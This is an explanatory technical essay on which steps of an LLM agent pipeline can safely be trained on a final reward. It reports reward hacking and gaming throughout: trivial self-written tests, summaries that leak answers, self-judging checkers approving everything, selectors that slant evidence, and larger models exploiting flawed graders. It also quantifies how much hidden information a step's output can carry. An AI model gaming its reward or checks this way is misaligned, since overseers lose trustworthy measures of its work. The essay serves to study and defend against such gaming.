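Whether developers optimize weights, prompts or the choice among attempts, they still have to decide which steps the final reward may shape. Five properties of a step seem to matter most. Experiments support some of them well, and the others are inferred from how training works. Nobody seems to have tested whether ranking a pipeline's steps by these properties predicts where gaming appears.

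### Five questions to ask about a step

The safety criterion with the best experimental support is whether a step can influence its own evaluation. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, the tests became trivial only when the step that wrote them was rewarded for the code passing them. A step can also influence its evaluation if it selects the evidence a checker will use, or if it is the checker.

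Safety also depends on how well the final reward measures what the designer wants. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a network against a grader that accepted some wrong outputs. When wrong outputs made up half of those accepted at the start, training raised the share of outputs that the grader accepted but lowered the share that were correct. When they made up a tenth, both shares rose. So before training, it is worth having people check a few hundred answers that the grader accepts to estimate how many are wrong. It also matters whether the grader scores work too high or too low. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several flawed graders and found that the model exploited undeserved credit when it could reach the behaviour that earned it. A grader that scored the work well below its true quality did little harm. The true score still rose from 0.73 to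 0.88 in one run and 0.84 in another, compared with an average of 0.87 under an exact grader.

The developer may not need the final reward to optimize a step if someone can judge the step's output without running the later steps and the check is hard to game. The experiments with step labels in mathematics support this.

There is less evidence on how much information an interface can carry. Leakage in concept models shows that models use spare capacity in a message, but no experiment seems to have varied only the capacity of the interface between two language models.

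We have to rely almost entirely on inference to tell whether a step's actions have lasting side effects. A bad query disappears when the run ends, but a sent email or an edited Wikipedia page remains, and later runs could use the edited page as evidence.

### What can pass through an interface

Suppose step 3 of the iron pipeline must choose exactly 3 of 10 documents and pass on their numbers in ascending order. It has $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ possible messages, which carry at most

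$$\log_2 120 \approx 6.9 \text{ bits}$$

A step that writes 50 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to

$$50 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 780 \text{ bits}$$

Most of those token strings are gibberish, so a fluent message carries much less. But even a tenth of that is enough for a date, a number or a short piece of advice to the next step.

Small design choices change these figures. Chen and colleagues showed their selector ten documents and let it output only digits, commas and the word "Document", mainly to make training more stable. It could still choose any number of documents in any order, which allows almost 10 million messages, or about 23 bits. Sorting the numbers before passing them on would reduce this to 10 bits, and also fixing the count at three would reduce it to about 7. Repeated selections add up, so an agent that makes 20 of these sorted, three-document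 selections for one question can pass on 138 bits.

Whether 7 bits is enough to pass on the answer depends on the question. An answer that could be any whole number up to a million takes about 20 bits, which is too many, but the answer to "Does iron help?" takes only one. The selector can settle that answer through its choice of evidence, without needing a code. If four of the ten trials found a benefit, it can choose three of those four, and a frozen answer writer that sees only those three will probably answer yes. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a courtroom version, in which a prosecutor plays down location data that supports an alibi and stresses ambiguous evidence, without inventing anything.

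*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) summarises the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, which limits how far such selection can go. In this theory, a sender controls what a receiver learns, but the receiver knows the sender's policy, so the receiver's beliefs must average out to what they were beforehand. Suppose that 30% of the supplements people ask about work, and that the answer writer says yes whenever the evidence makes a benefit at least 50% likely. A selector optimized for yeses could get them for at most 60% of the questions, since $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. This limit applies only if the answer writer allows for the selector's bias. A frozen answer writer that takes the three documents at face value could say yes whenever three favourable documents exist.

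Having people label which documents are relevant would help with this, as would a rule that the largest trials always go through, but narrowing the interface further wouldn't solve it.

### Paying for measured work

Economists met a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. (In 1989, a geography teacher in South Carolina improved her rating by passing test answers to her students.)

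A simple version of their model has a worker who spends $t_1$ hours on measured work and $t_2$ hours on unmeasured work. Only the total number of hours affects how tiring the job is. The wage is

$$w = \alpha x + \beta, \qquad x = t_1 + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is measured performance, $\varepsilon$ is measurement error, $\alpha$ is the strength of the incentive and $\beta$ is fixed pay. People will do some work willingly without a bonus, say 40 hours. If $\alpha = 0$, the worker doesn't mind how those hours are divided and will follow the employer's instructions. If $\alpha$ is even slightly positive, every hour moved from unmeasured to measured work raises the worker's pay and costs nothing, so $t_2$ falls to zero.

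Suppose the employer's benefit is $t_1 \times t_2$, so neither kind of work is useful without the other. On a fixed wage, the worker splits the time evenly and produces $20 \times 20 = 400$. With a bonus for the measured work, the worker may put in 50 hours, but spends them all on that work and produces $50 \times 0 = 0$. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured work.

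They then ask how an employer should divide many tasks between two identical workers. In their model, one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest, with weak incentives. This suggests that a single pipeline step shouldn't both find evidence and judge it. The developer could split such a step in two, give each part its own weights, and use the final reward to train only the part whose work it measures well.

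They also find that when a worker uses a machine whose condition is hard to measure, an employer who owns the machine should weaken the incentives for output, or the worker will neglect the machine. This is the best theoretical support for keeping strong rewards away from steps with lasting side effects. Another of their results is that employers should restrict workers' other activities more tightly when performance is hard to measure, which resembles giving a step a narrow interface when its work is hard to score.

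*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI agents. It proves that an agent with limited resources, driven partly by its evaluation, will put too little into qualities that the evaluation omits. Wang and Huang also argue that tools make this worse because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the evaluation covers a shrinking share of the relevant qualities unless it grows as fast as the number of pairs. This argument depends on their assumption that a fixed share of pairs adds a quality of its own, which would not hold for tools that rarely work together.

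The analogy holds in that stronger pressure on a partial measure can damage whatever the measure leaves out, but the mechanism is different. A worker has to divide hours between two tasks, while a trained step can improve at both, as a model does when it learns to read more carefully. An unmeasured quality can also suffer even when the step has resources to spare, as happened when Pham and colleagues' model learned to give short copied answers.

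The job-design result also assumes that each task has its own measure. In a pipeline, one final score depends on every step, and the query writer supplies what the answer writer reads, so giving them separate jobs doesn't stop the query writer from learning the answer writer's weaknesses. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to regroup tasks. But a developer can do things an employer can't, such as freeze a step, restore an earlier version or run it on a thousand altered inputs.

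### The iron pipeline, step by step

The table applies these criteria to the iron pipeline and to two steps that many agents add (choosing tools and breaking a task into parts). The recommendations are judgements and assume that each step has its own weights.

| Step | Can someone check it alone? | What it can pass on | Influence over its own score | Recommended training signal | Main remaining risk |
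|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarify the question | Yes, the user can confirm it | Free text to every later step | High, since it can substitute an easier question | Imitation and users' corrections | Hints to later steps |
| 2. Write queries | Partly, by whether they find known studies | Free text, but only to the search engine | Low | Finding known studies, then the final reward if it still helps | Favouring sources that the grader likes |
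| 3. Select documents | Yes, with relevance labels | Three sorted numbers, about 7 bits | Moderate | Relevance labels, then a little final reward | One-sided selection |
| 4. Extract passages | Yes, against the documents | Exact quotations | High, since the checker sees only these | Imitation, with a score for covering contrary findings | Omissions |
| 5. Write the answer | Partly, against the passages | Free text to the user | High if a model grades it | Imitation and support for each sentence; the final reward only with exact reference answers | Wording that pleases the grader |
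| 6. Check the answer | Yes, with planted errors | A verdict and corrections | Very high if its verdict counts towards the reward | Labelled errors, then freeze it | Errors unlike those in training |
| Choose tools | Partly, against lists of needed calls | A tool's name and inputs | Depends on the tools | Needed calls and the final reward for read-only tools; approval for the rest | Lasting changes |
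| Break up the task | Hardly | Free-text instructions | High, since it can set easy subtasks | Approval; the final reward only where answers are exact and the other steps are frozen | Instructions that contain the answer |

Query writing is the best candidate for training on the final reward because, although queries are free text, no later step in this design reads them. A query such as "iron reduces fatigue" can still slant the search results, but it can affect the answer only through those results. Agents like Search-R1 lack this protection because the same model writes the queries and rereads them before answering. The choice of frozen answer writer also matters. *QAgent* (2025) found that a search agent earned higher rewards with a larger answer writer, because the larger model already contained more knowledge, but generalised slightly better when trained with a smaller one.

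A document selector should be trained on relevance labels first, because joint training can weaken the pressure on it to choose well. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) trained a document ranker and an answer writer together and found that the answer writer came to depend less on careful ranking.

Breaking up a task is the hardest step to decide on, because optimizing it carries both high risk and high possible gain. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) trained only a planner, which chooses the next action, on the final outcome and froze the other modules. Average accuracy rose by 17.2 points. Training the planner to imitate GPT-4o lowered accuracy by 19.0 points, even though using GPT-4o itself as the planner raised it by 5.8. Imitation can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, at least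 when the planner learns from a fixed set of another model's runs. These scores don't show whether the trained planner put answers in its instructions. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) offers a compromise by rewarding a planner for how completely it uses the tools a task needs, instead of for the answer. Such a reward should also penalize unnecessary calls, since agents rewarded only for completeness have learned to call every tool.

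### Tests, summaries and final checks

Three kinds of step are poor candidates for training on the final reward because later steps, or the grader, rely on them for accurate information.

A step that writes tests can raise the final score by writing easy ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding tests for letting correct code pass encourages trivial tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead train two separate models, rewarding the coder more when its code passes and the tester more when that code fails. They run every test on a known correct solution and replace any wrong expected answer, so that correct code can pass. The resulting coders matched or outperformed those trained on human-written tests. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, uses one model for both jobs but rewards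 a test only if better code is more likely to pass it. Both methods need an independent source of correct solutions or tests, so neither would help where nobody knows the right answer.

A summary can give the answer instead of the evidence for it. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) trained a model to condense long documents into short notes for a frozen answer writer, and rewarded it when the answer was right. A rule withheld the reward from notes that took shortcuts, such as stating the answer outright. Without the rule, the share of notes flagged as shortcuts rose from 0.9% to 71.7%. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference also rose, from 51.8% to 61.7%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have removed the rule.

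Developers can train a summariser without any final reward. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the history of an agent's work. They hid about half of the original history and had a frozen model reconstruct it from the summary and the visible half. A judge model scored how much the reconstruction recovered and how much it invented, and longer summaries lost points. Leaving out an inconvenient result therefore lowers the summariser's reward whenever that result is in the hidden half.

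On a set of difficult search questions, an agent scored 0.48 with these summaries and 0.52 with its full history. It scored 0.29 when the same small model wrote the summaries without the training, and 0.32 with a summariser trained on the agent's own behaviour. A drawback of the method is that it rewards keeping everything in the history equally, whether or not it is relevant to the question. On a test of memory for long conversations, the summaries scored only 0.47, compared with 0.77 for the full history.

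A final checker can game its reward more directly than any other step, by approving everything. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote responses, judged them against a checklist and trained on its own verdicts. It learned to answer "yes" to almost every item. After 400 training steps, its reward had improved, but its score on an independent instruction-following test had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Training with a separate judge raised scores on the same test by up to 11.1 points. Dash and colleagues stabilised the single model by also training it on labelled judgements and penalising it for approving too much. A developer who has those labels can instead use them to train a separate checker, then keep it fixed.

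### Testing a step after optimizing it

After a developer optimizes a step, four tests can show whether it still does its job. Each test compares the pipeline with a copy saved before the optimization, on a few hundred questions held out from training. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points and don't come from any experiment.

1. **Swap in a different downstream model.** Replace the answer writer with a model from another family, for both the old and the new version of the step. The step fails if less than half of its gain survives, because it has probably learned one reader's quirks.
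2. **Alter information that should not matter.** For the iron question, change the country where a trial took place, or add that the user hopes iron works. The step fails if the answer changes clearly more often than it does when the developer simply reruns the same input.
3. **Corrupt evidence that should matter.** Reverse the main finding of the largest trial, or replace the step's output with output from another question. The step fails if the answers mostly stay the same.
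4. **Score the results on an unused measure.** Use a measure that played no part in training or in choosing among versions. The step fails if the training score rises while this measure stays flat or falls.

Several trained steps have passed the swap test. *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) reports that its search planner worked with different frozen answer writers. *Generation Navigator* (2026) trains a model to direct an image generator, and replacing the model that reviews the images changed performance by no more than 3 points. The notes in *Thinking as Compression* also worked well with three other answer writers. Those notes came from the version with the rule against shortcuts, but the version without it would probably have passed too, because any answer writer can copy an answer from the notes.

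The developer should include a much stronger answer writer in the swap to catch plain leaks. If the stronger writer improves the old pipeline but not the new one, the new step may be supplying guesses that the writer just repeats.

The second test exposed the use of nationality in the loan task. It includes a rerun of the unchanged input because a language model's answers vary by chance. Suppose that, out of 300 answers, 4% change on a plain rerun and 11% change when the trial's country is changed. The gap of 21 answers is about three times what chance would typically produce, so the step fails. The third test uses evidence swaps like those in Proof-of-Use, but measures their effect on the agent's final answer rather than on its opinion of a document. Both tests are needed because a pipeline that ignores all its evidence will pass the second, and one that reacts to everything will pass the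 third.

A measure left out of training is most informative when it is a different kind of measure from the training score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey about robots, recommends scoring results with both the training grader and graders that were not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer medical and scientific questions. A grader gave credit for each item on a checklist, and three stronger models served as an outside panel. With a weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical items early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

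That would look like success for the strong grader, but judges who compared whole answers without the checklist preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete by the checklist's standard but less accurate and concise. A better panel using the same checklist could not detect these losses.

### What changes with a stronger model

A step may pass every test only because its model is too weak to find the flaw in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of varying ability on flawed rewards in four simulated environments. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one, and the true score sometimes dropped sharply once ability passed a threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding. After training,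 a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed its reward 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families did so 45% to 50% of the time.

Other results conflict with this. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, and stronger agents had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though the gap never reached zero. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak grader, undeserved credit rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

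These findings are compatible, because a more capable model can do the task honestly more often but can also find more shortcuts. *SpecBench* compared finished models, some of which could do the work, while the other studies trained models in setups with a flaw they could exploit. A stronger query writer may therefore game less on easy questions and more on questions it still can't answer.

The objection is strongest against safeguards that depend on the model's limits. A leak detector may catch only clumsy leaks, a librarian may see through only simple tricks, and a writer that can't guess the answers today may guess them next year. Other safeguards don't weaken as models improve. Three sorted document numbers carry 7 bits no matter how capable the selector is, although a better selector can slant its choice more skilfully. A read-only tool can't edit a page, provided its software is secure.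 If no reward or shared weights connect two steps, using a stronger model doesn't add such a connection.

A developer should therefore repeat the tests whenever they replace a model, even a frozen one, because a new answer writer may respond to cues that the old one missed. They should also repeat the tests when they add steps to the pipeline. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that tool-using agents generally exploited flaws more often in longer chains of steps, and that the rise was steeper for models trained mainly by RL. The rate jumped at five steps, when the tasks began to include hidden checks, so what the agent must do in the added step may matter more than the number of steps.
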